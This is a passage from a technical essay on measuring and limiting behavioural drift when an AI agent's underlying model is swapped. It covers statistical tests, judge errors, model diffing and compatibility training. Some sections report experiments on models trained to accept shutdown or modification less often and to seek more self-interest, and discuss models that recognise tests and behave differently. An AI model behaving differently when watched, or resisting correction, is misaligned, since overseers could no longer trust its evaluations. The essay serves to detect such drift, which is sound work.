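| Average cost of a code upgrade run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

On the architecture tasks, the two models had the same completion rate, so an operator who measured only completion would have seen no drift. But Sonnet 5's median token use was 12 times the other model's. On one task, designing a system to analyse data from connected devices, one Sonnet 5 run used 16,000 tokens and another used 6.6 million.

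The cost figures are hard to reconcile with the token counts. Sonnet 5 is only a third cheaper per token, so a run with 12 times as many tokens should cost much more, yet its architecture runs were cheaper on average. Two things may partly explain the discrepancy: the token figure is a median while the cost is a mean, and cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new input.

The improvement in code upgrades depends heavily on one task. Sonnet 4.6 failed six of its 15 runs, and five of those failures came from a request to upgrade a project to version 1.22.0. Each time it chose version 1.22.1, which it had found in Microsoft's documentation. Sonnet 5 used the requested version in all five of its runs. The models did weigh the user's instruction against a document differently, but one task isn't enough to show that Sonnet 5 is better at code upgrades generally. Neither model got the configuration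 right in any of the upgrades.

Microsoft sells Copilot and wrote much of the documentation that the agent used, although it makes neither model. The author works on making Microsoft's products easier for agents to use, and recommends checking the documentation before paying for a newer model. There were only five runs per task, a language model scored them, and the article reports no confidence intervals. Each model also ran at its own default reasoning effort, as the author acknowledged in reply to a reader, and this may account for some of the extra tokens. The comparison is useful mainly as an example of how a swap can change an agent's cost and methods more than its completion rate.

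### Does an agent's identity lie in its files or in its model?

Many designers keep an agent's identity outside the model. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, one file, SOUL.md, contains the agent's role, style and lasting constraints, and another contains its accumulated memory. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet. Ada's identity consists entirely of text and memories that the software adds to each request, and the paper calls this design model-agnostic. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the persistent agent as its identity, memory and code, so by this definition an operator can replace the model without ending the agent.

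That last position is partly a definition, which experiments can't refute. A shop can define its support agent as whichever model currently reads its files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* treats how an agent acts out its identity as a separate question. The claim that matters for behavioural drift is that the same files produce the same behaviour under different models.

There is good evidence that some material outside the model strongly influences an agent's behaviour. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents in a simulated society but left their persona prompts in place. One agent had fallen silent before the swap, and the agent that received its memory and history was inactive for the next 24 hours, despite having a different persona. Behaviour followed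 the memory and history, which casts doubt on any design that relies on a short persona file to keep an agent stable. But the experiment didn't test whether memory outweighs a change of model.

The experiments that switched models mid-conversation support the same view. Inheriting another model's conversation could change results by about as much as the difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* found that inheriting another model's free-form notes also raised or lowered accuracy, depending on the direction of the switch. The paper concludes that operators should treat a model upgrade as a migration of the agent's memory.

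The results from Kang and colleagues favour the view that an agent's identity lies more in its model than in its persona and memory files. If identity lay mainly in the files, loading the same ones should have brought the three models closer together, but the gap between the most and least compliant model widened from 2.8 points without them to 3.3 with them. Gemma also went from last place to first. The test is limited, however, because every agent kept its role and rules even without the persona and memory, so the experiment removed only part of its external text. The memory was also just three short entries, far less than an agent would accumulate in months of work.

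The comparisons of OpenAI's models and Microsoft's test of Copilot also count against the strong claim that text alone determines behaviour, because the behaviour changed while the prompts stayed the same. They don't show that the model matters more than the files, since nobody varied the files. To compare the two influences, researchers would have to test several models on the same tasks, each with several sets of memories that agents had built up over long periods.

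The limited evidence suggests that files can carry over facts, past decisions and habits, but the model affects how much weight the agent gives them. Suppose the shop's notes record that the old agent refunded regular customers without asking for a photo. The new model can read this, but it may treat it as a rule for every regular customer, a one-off exception, or a mistake to avoid.

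## How can drift be measured, and how small a drift can be ruled out?

To measure drift, an operator runs both agents twice on the same cases and checks whether the old and new agents differ from each other more than each differs from itself between runs. A test can put an upper limit on drift but can't show that it is zero. The limit depends mainly on the number of independent cases. For example, if two agents agree on all of 300 such cases, they may still disagree on up to about 1% of similar ones.

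### Comparing each model with itself

Suppose the old agent refunds a certain complaint with probability $p$ and the new agent refunds it with probability $q$. Two runs of the old agent disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the new one with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the shop takes one run of each agent and subtracts the average of these two rates from their disagreement, the result is

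$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

This is zero only if the agents refund with the same probability. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.7$, the two agents disagree 34% of the time. But the old agent disagrees with itself 18% of the time and the new one 42%, which averages 30%. So 30 of the 34 percentage points are replication variance, and the other 4 are due to the replacement.

Measuring drift requires rerunning both the old agent and the new one. Suppose the old agent refunds at random half the time and the new agent always refunds. They disagree 50% of the time, as often as two runs of the old agent do, so rerunning only the old agent would suggest no drift. But two runs of the new agent never disagree, so the average disagreement between runs of the same agent is 25%. The remaining 25 points are drift.

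In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan ran a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, on 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from chance alone. Moving an unmodified model to a different server instance also changed its scores by up to about 3 points, so the old and new models should run on the same equipment where possible.

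The shop can't do this for GPT-5 once OpenAI stops serving it, so the shop needs to save repeated runs and their settings beforehand.

### Pairing cases and counting changed decisions

Giving both agents the same complaints removes one source of noise, because neither agent can get an easier set by luck. Suppose the old agent handles 900 of 1,000 complaints correctly and the new one 890. On 20 complaints the new agent is right where the old one was wrong, and on 30 it is the other way round. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses among $n$ cases, the standard error of the change (the typical size of its sampling error) is

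$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 0.71 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points. If the shop had tested the agents on separate sets of 1,000 complaints, the standard error would have been 1.37 points, and matching the precision of the paired test would have taken almost four times as many complaints.

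The gains and losses also show what the average hides:

| Gains in 1,000 | Losses in 1,000 | Change in score | 95% interval | Complaints whose result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.6 to +0.6 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −2.0 to +2.0 | 10% |
| 20 | 30 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | 5% |

The first two replacements have the same effect on the score, but the second changes the result for ten times as many customers. Some of these changes would also appear if the shop reran the old agent. To find out which complaints are really handled worse, the shop has to run each one many times, as Xu and Wu did in their tests of OpenAI's models.

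An agent's decision can change even when both versions count as correct. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose classifying each outcome by type, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a human or authorising an action, and measuring the share of requests for which the type changes between versions. Someone should inspect those requests, although a change of type isn't necessarily a fault. The measure misses changes within a type, such as a right answer becoming wrong, so Abbas and colleagues also recommend scoring correctness.

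All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Kaplan's 180 questions on self-interest were 30 basic questions in six wordings each. Correlation between wordings multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three, so the 180 questions could provide only as much information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan therefore calculated intervals by resampling the 30 basic questions, keeping the wordings of each together. Similarly, Betley and colleagues used eight questions, so even a thousand answers would be evidence about only those eight.

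### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

In the example with 20 gains and 30 losses, the interval includes zero, so the change isn't statistically significant. But the interval also includes a loss of 2.4 points, so the test can't rule out a loss that large. A test that is too small will usually find no significant difference, even if there is a real one.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is too large to accept unless the data rule that out. The shop first decides how large a change it can accept, say 2 percentage points in either direction. If it gets 5,000 complaints a month, that is up to 100 more or fewer correct results. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks that all of it lies between −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for a fall and one for a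 rise, each with a 5% chance of error.

| Complaints | Gains | Losses | Change | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | −1.0 | −4.7 to +2.7 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | −1.0 | −2.2 to +0.2 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 200 | 300 | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the new agent is almost certainly worse, but by less than the shop cares about. In the first two rows, there isn't enough data to tell whether the new agent is worse, or whether any drop is small enough for the shop to accept.

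The shop has to fix the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at the second row, choose a margin of 2.5 points and declare the agents equivalent. It also needs a limit on changed decisions. With 50 gains and 50 losses, the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the agents pass as equivalent within 2 points even though 10% of results have changed.

### What a clean test rules out

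If two agents disagree on a fraction $d$ of cases, the probability of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent cases is $(1-d)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $d$ is the value for which this probability is 5%:

$$d = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 cases shows a disagreement, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.99%. The true rate may well be lower, but if it were above 0.99%, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be less than 5%. One disagreement in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would require a total of about 475 cases with only that one disagreement.

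A task with many decisions needs a much lower rate per decision. If a task has 100 decisions, the probability that the agents disagree at least once is at most 100 times the average rate per decision:

| Clean independent decisions | Upper limit per decision | Upper limit per 100-decision task |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The shop could instead compare 300 whole tasks. If the agents never disagree, the 95% limit is again about 1% per task. These tasks also contain 30,000 decisions, so the comparison takes a similar amount of computing, but the limit no longer depends on decisions within a task being independent. For agents that choose without randomness, the shop can make the comparison by replaying the old agent's recorded runs.

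The rule requires the cases to be an independent random sample of those the agent will meet. Testing on old complaints, however many, gives no limit for new kinds of complaint. If the 300 cases are really 30 complaints with ten near-copies of each, the limit could be as high as 9.5%. The shop must also choose the number of cases in advance. It can't keep testing until it gets a clean run of 300, or correct the agent's instructions after a failure and count the same cases again.

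An agent that acts partly at random will rarely show zero differences after a model replacement, because its behaviour varies between runs even when the model stays the same. The rule of three still works for a particular event, such as the agent deleting an account without being asked. If there are no deletions in 300 runs, the deletion rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a deletion.

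Rare situations are easier to test than rare actions. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat to sue, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any. But the shop could collect 300 past conversations with threats and run the new agent on those. If the agent deletes no accounts in these tests, its deletion rate in such conversations is at most about 1%, which amounts to at most about one unwanted deletion per 100,000 conversations overall.

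### Testing an agent one run at a time

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that running an agent 100 times on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run cost $5 to $15. Sequential testing reduces the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the old agent succeeded 90% of the time and the shop wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing such a fall. AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. Each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)$, or −0.118, and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.693. The new agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if the score rises to 2.89, so it could pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

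By the standard formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula in the report.) The test can take longer if the true rate is between those two values. The stopping limits account for checking the data repeatedly. Applying an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result would cause many more false alarms.

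AgentAssay also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and just over 85% after 200. The verdict is therefore inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, and the agent passes after 200.

The rule for comparing two versions is less satisfactory. It reports a failure only if the observed fall is statistically significant and at least some minimum $\delta$. If the true fall is exactly $\delta$, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time, however many runs are made, and the rule will then report no failure. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that, with enough runs, the rule detects a true fall of $\delta$ with any chosen probability, such as 90%.

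A pass under this rule doesn't prove equivalence either. An agent passes if the fall isn't significant and the test had enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a fall of $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 10 percentage points and 90% power, an agent can pass even though the data are compatible with a fall of about 11 points. An equivalence test would avoid this.

A success-or-failure verdict also discards most of what happened in a run. AgentAssay can instead summarise each run as a list of numbers, a "behavioural fingerprint" covering features such as tool use, and compare the two versions' averages. This could reveal that the shop's agent had stopped looking up orders, even if it gave the same refunds. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of changes in an experiment where success rates detected none. But in the main set of runs, five models averaged only about 100 to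 560 tokens per run, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

### Known doses of harmful training

Before relying on a test that finds no drift, one should check that it can detect known drift. Kaplan created such drift by training versions of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions each, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The versions trained only on correct answers served as the baseline, like the secure-code versions in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

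Another language model classified the replies to three sets of questions. They tested whether the model declined resources or powers that its task didn't require, whether it accepted being stopped or modified, and whether it refused harmful requests. For the first set, the changes in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, were:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning phase |
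|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful answers had a rate of acceptable answers within about 3 points of the baseline's, by a 90% interval. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. An equivalence result for one setting therefore may not hold in another. This matters for replacements because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a new model may have a different default.

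In a separate experiment with the 75% version, up to 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before the model had finished. Filling that space with dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to remove some of the drift, though this result is less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up, since misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer occurred in under 2% of replies.

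One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. Reasoning also raises every version's score towards 100%, which leaves less room for differences between them, but this can't account for a 30-point gap.

The drift was also concentrated in particular areas. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which wasn't significant, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest, and the score on those fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because when someone picks an area for its large effect, chance has probably inflated that effect.

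With 30 basic questions, the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off or in Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

The study covers only two small models and deliberate training on bad advice. It includes no cases where a supplier replaced a model. Most versions came from a single training run. Kaplan calculated the equivalence bounds after seeing the data, so they describe what the experiments could rule out but aren't equivalence tests with a margin fixed in advance. The comparisons with reasoning enabled used different server instances, which could account for differences of up to 3 points.

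### Judges that make mistakes

In Kaplan's comparisons, the classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the random variation, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better classifier would. But a classifier can also make consistent errors, which don't shrink as the number of questions grows.

Kaplan argues that such errors cancel when the same judge rates both versions. This is true if nothing has changed, but a real difference shrinks. If a judge flags a fraction $s$ of the bad answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the good ones, then

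$$\text{measured change} = (s-f)\times\text{true change}$$

When checked, Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. At those rates, a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would be measured as 7.7. Missed cases also limit what a test that finds no disagreements can rule out. If a judge misses 23% of disagreements, finding none in 300 cases rules out only rates above about 1.3%.

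The judge's errors don't cancel if they depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose both agents give bad answers 5% of the time, but the new one writes more persuasively. If the judge misses 10% of the old agent's bad answers and 30% of the new one's, the measured rates are 4.5% and 3.5%, which looks like an improvement even though the true rate hasn't changed. A null test can't reveal this, because both of its samples come from the same model. The shop would need people to check a sample of answers from each agent without knowing which agent wrote them.

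### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If the new model does this and the old one doesn't, they can agree on every test case but still behave differently in use. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Kaplan's own questions were easy to recognise as test questions, with two language models rating them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. But among the 30 questions on self-interest, the more test-like ones showed no more or less drift than the others. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers into the prompt of an unmodified Qwen, the model mentioned on 75% of questions that it was being tested, but its score hardly changed. These results make it less likely that recognising the test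 shaped the findings, though they don't cover a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

Using real requests is a partial defence. The shop could send a random sample of incoming complaints to both agents and carry out only the old agent's actions. The new agent would then see ordinary complaints, but the shop wouldn't learn how customers respond to what the new agent does.

### Detecting a change that the supplier didn't announce

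Sometimes an operator doesn't know whether the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test this by collecting answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

$$\text{similarity within the first sample} + \text{similarity within the second} - 2\times\text{similarity between them}$$

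It uses the same idea as comparing each agent with itself. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, one can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the original value.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It detected the replacement of one model with another more reliably, with 100% power for most pairs, although it sometimes missed replacements between Llama models. The test also detected further training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles.

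In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than $1. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the official Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.)

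Two agents can match on this statistic and still behave differently. Suppose the old agent looks up the order and refunds half the time, and asks the customer and declines the other half. The new agent looks up the order and declines half the time, and asks the customer and refunds the other half. Each step is as common under one agent as under the other, so the statistic is zero, even though the agents never take the same pair of steps.

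When a replacement is announced, a test for whether the model has changed is unnecessary. GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are known to be different models, and the test will confirm this with enough samples. The size of the difference is more informative but still hard to interpret, because it was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy in the researchers' coding tests. The method is most useful between replacements, as a cheap regular check that the supplier is still serving the model the shop tested. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, which checks whether the service's answers rank as expected among about 100 answers from a local copy. It requires token probabilities from that copy, so it works only for models whose weights are available.

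### Searching for differences that nobody specified

All the tests so far depend on someone choosing the right cases or measures. Model diffing instead searches for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for.

One approach examines the models' internal activations. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a method that breaks activations into features, each roughly corresponding to a concept, and builds a shared dictionary of features for two models with different architectures. Earlier versions tended to match features that were really different, so the new one reserves separate sections of the dictionary for features that only one model has. To check what a feature does, the researchers strengthen or suppress it and observe the model's answers.

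A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen, absent from Llama, that is associated with support for the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it got Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The comparison also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening that feature produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it's less clear that it influences Llama's ordinary answers. Repeating the search found the Qwen feature five times out of five and the Llama feature four times.

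The tool produces thousands of candidate features, and Anthropic warns that only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The researchers had not yet applied it to frontier models. It also needs access to a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, which needs the same access, to show that a narrowly trained model's activations reveal the subject of its training.

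The shop can see only its models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares methods designed for this situation and finds that simple ones using a language model perform competitively. The shop could give a language model several hundred pairs of replies from the old and new agents and ask it to describe how the agents differ.

The results of any search method are hypotheses. If a search produces 1,000 candidate differences and none is real, about 50 will still look significant when each is tested at the 5% level. If one candidate is that the new agent offers vouchers more often, the shop should test it on complaints that the search didn't use, with a paired comparison and an interval.

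A search that finds no difference puts no upper limit on drift, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a difference that exists. Introducing a difference of known size can help here too. The shop could change the old agent's instructions so that it offers vouchers in 5% of cases, then check whether the search finds the change.

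## Which methods keep a new model's behaviour close to the old one's, and at what cost?

Developers who train the new model themselves can make closeness to the old one part of the training objective. Most of these methods control the average difference in behaviour over the training cases, and they can reduce the new model's improvement over the old one. A shop that rents an unrelated model usually can't train it this way. It can restrict what the model can do, how many customers it deals with and for how long, but most of these measures limit the consequences of drift more than the drift itself.

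### Penalising distance from the old policy

If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $r$ the reward, training with the usual KL penalty chooses the new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the optimal policy, which they take from earlier work. It multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can therefore become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. This limit covers even the rare actions that a small average KL divergence can miss. For answers that earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the optimum looks like this:

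| $\beta$ | Largest increase in any answer's probability | New success rate if the old one was 50% | New success rate if the old one was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A strong penalty prevents the new model from learning what the old one could rarely do. Chen and colleagues used a weak penalty of 0.05, and removing it made little difference to what their models learned or forgot, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The penalty may have made little difference because, as the table shows, one this weak hardly restricts the optimum, although real training usually stops before reaching the optimum.

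A trust region instead limits how far the policy can move in one update. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues justified this approach with a bound for their algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). The bound uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average choice in the same situation. Let $L$ be the old policy's value plus the new policy's expected advantages in the situations that the old policy visits. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest advantage in absolute size, and $D$ the largest KL divergence between the policies in any situation, with the old policy first. The new policy's value is then at least

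$$L - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and $D = 0.001$, the new policy's performance can fall below the estimate $L$ by at most 0.36. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises that limit to 39.6.

This is a bound on reward, and many actions can change without affecting reward. In *open*, looking up the order and asking the customer are equally good, so both have an advantage of zero. An agent that goes from a 50/50 split between them to 60/40 changes one decision in ten and gets the same reward.

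By Pinsker's inequality, the limit on $D$ restricts how much the choice of action can change in a single update. If $D$ is at most 0.01, the total variation (TV) distance in any situation is at most 0.071 per update. After 15 updates these limits add up to more than 1, the largest possible TV distance, so they guarantee nothing about the distance from the original policy. In practice, TRPO limits the average KL divergence over visited situations instead of the maximum, so the change in a single situation can exceed 0.071. A penalty on divergence from the original model avoids the accumulation over updates, but it is still averaged over situations.

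### Matching the old model only where it was right

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce the old one's output probabilities, usually by minimising the average KL divergence on a set of training inputs. A perfect copy would have no negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), but it would also repeat all of the old model's mistakes.

Suppose refunding is the right response to three kinds of complaint. For one kind, a fraction $\ell$ of the training examples recommend a refund, and the old model refunds with probability $q$. The new model minimises the log loss on the examples plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old model, with the old model first. Its refund probability is then a weighted average:

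$$\frac{\ell + \lambda q}{1+\lambda}$$

In the table below, $\lambda$ is 2, and the agent refunds if the probability is above 0.5. The examples about damaged goods are few and happen to contain many errors.

| Complaint | Number | Old model | New model, examples only | Matching the old model everywhere | Matching it only where it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
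| Damaged goods | 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Wrong item | 20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Right answers | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Negative flips | | | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Training the new model to match the old one on every complaint removes the ten negative flips but brings back the old model's 20 mistakes on complaints about wrong items. Matching the old model only where it was right avoids both problems, but developers have to know the right answers to do this. The example also assumes that training on one kind of complaint doesn't affect the others.

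Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, named the general aim of reducing errors and negative flips together. Their method, focal distillation, gives more weight to matching the old model on examples that it classified correctly. In a real network, examples share weights, so pulling the new model towards the old one on some inputs also affects the rest. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for Positive-Congruent Training*, give preliminary results for an image classifier whose architecture and amount of training data both changed. The last column follows from subtracting negative flips from the new model's errors:

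| Method | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Negative flips | Errors that both models make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.3% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 20.3% |
| Focal distillation | 35.7% | 28.6% | 2.3% | 26.2% |
| Ensemble | 31.9% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 19.3% |

For every 1,000 images, focal distillation avoided 12 negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), but it kept about 60 more of the old model's mistakes, causing about 48 more errors in total. That may be acceptable if customers have built a process around what the old model gets right, but not for someone who mainly wants accuracy.

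An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, reduced negative flips without this loss, but it had 100 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the single models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one network reduces negative flips as well as such an ensemble, without the extra computation in use. The paper's main proposal is to average the weights of the old and new models.

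Averaging two networks' weights makes sense only if their units still correspond. An earlier section described a tiny ReLU network and an equivalent copy with its two units swapped. Averaging those two gives a network that always outputs zero, because the input weights cancel. The method therefore suits further training of one model much better than a switch to an unrelated one.

None of these training methods guarantees a particular rate of negative flips. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues began with a strict limit on that rate, then relaxed it into an extra term in the training loss. The 2026 paper applies such a limit to a system that can decline to answer. The system keeps one answering model and adds only the option to abstain, with a threshold set on held-out data to limit how many correct answers it loses. Abstaining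 can remove a correct answer but can't add a wrong one.

### Compatibility adapters for language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to language models. When a supplier releases a new base model, a developer who trained the old one for a task would usually train the new one for the same task. MUSCLE instead trains a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the new base model. The adapter learns from the new model trained the usual way, which is more accurate, and from the old model where its predictions were already correct.

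Echterhoff and colleagues reported that an adapter reduced negative flips, answers that were right before the update and wrong after it, by up to 40% when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. If 5% of answers would otherwise be negative flips, a 40% reduction would leave 3%. They tested separate tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, maths and summaries, so this early result doesn't show how well an adapter would preserve the behaviour of an agent that uses tools over many steps. To use an adapter, the developer needs training data for the task, the old model's predictions and permission to add weights to the new model.

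*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents one of the newer training methods, but much of the later work measures negative flips in updates that nobody trained for compatibility. Sheng and Lu report a case in which Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". *RAGFlip* (2026) counts negative flips query by query when an operator replaces a retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model. The new retriever is trained separately and used unmodified, as a rented language model would be.

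### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

The training method also affects how far a model's behaviour moves. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, which often come from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the answers come from the current version of the model, known as the policy.

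Suppose the old model responds to a complaint by looking up the order 60% of the time, asking the customer 30% of the time and wrongly declining the other 10%. A new model can always be right by dropping the wrong response and keeping the other two in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the old model, with the new one first, is then 0.105. A model that copies supervised examples in which the response is always to ask the customer is also always right, but its KL divergence is 1.20. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the first solution is the closest to the old model among those that are always right, and that reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution under idealised conditions.

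Researchers used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used no KL penalty, and afterwards tested skills unrelated to the training. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved the old skills almost completely, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them substantially.

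To find out what predicts this forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that could classify both digits and clothing, and trained it further to name any digit with the same parity (odd or even) as the one in the image. They then measured how much worse it had become at classifying clothing. The KL divergence on the digit images, with the old network first, predicted this decline with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve explained 96% of the variation. The $R^2$ was 0.80 for TV and between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of the change in weights. In language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. Training the small network on supervised labels designed to keep it close to the old one caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

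The experiments and the proof use KL divergence in opposite directions. For a single prompt this makes no difference, because the same policy minimises both at any fixed error rate. But a network that shares weights across many prompts may be unable to reach the minimum on all of them at once, and then different policies can minimise the two directions.

Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on those questions by 11.1 percentage points but lowered it on other tasks by an average of 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 14.6 points, with no loss on the other tasks. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 ($R^2$ =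 0.27).

Much of this disagreement comes from combining different tasks. The KL divergence was at most 61 for instruction-following and 48 for general knowledge, but reached 1,255 for arithmetic puzzles. Models trained on the puzzles didn't forget correspondingly more. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlations are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, but each rests on only six models and mostly reflects the contrast between the two training methods. Among models with supervised fine-tuning, a larger KL divergence didn't reliably mean more forgetting. In one pair of Llama models, the one with a KL divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points and the one with 48.4 lost 28.9. KL divergence on the new task therefore seems useful as a warning sign, but a given value doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of skill.

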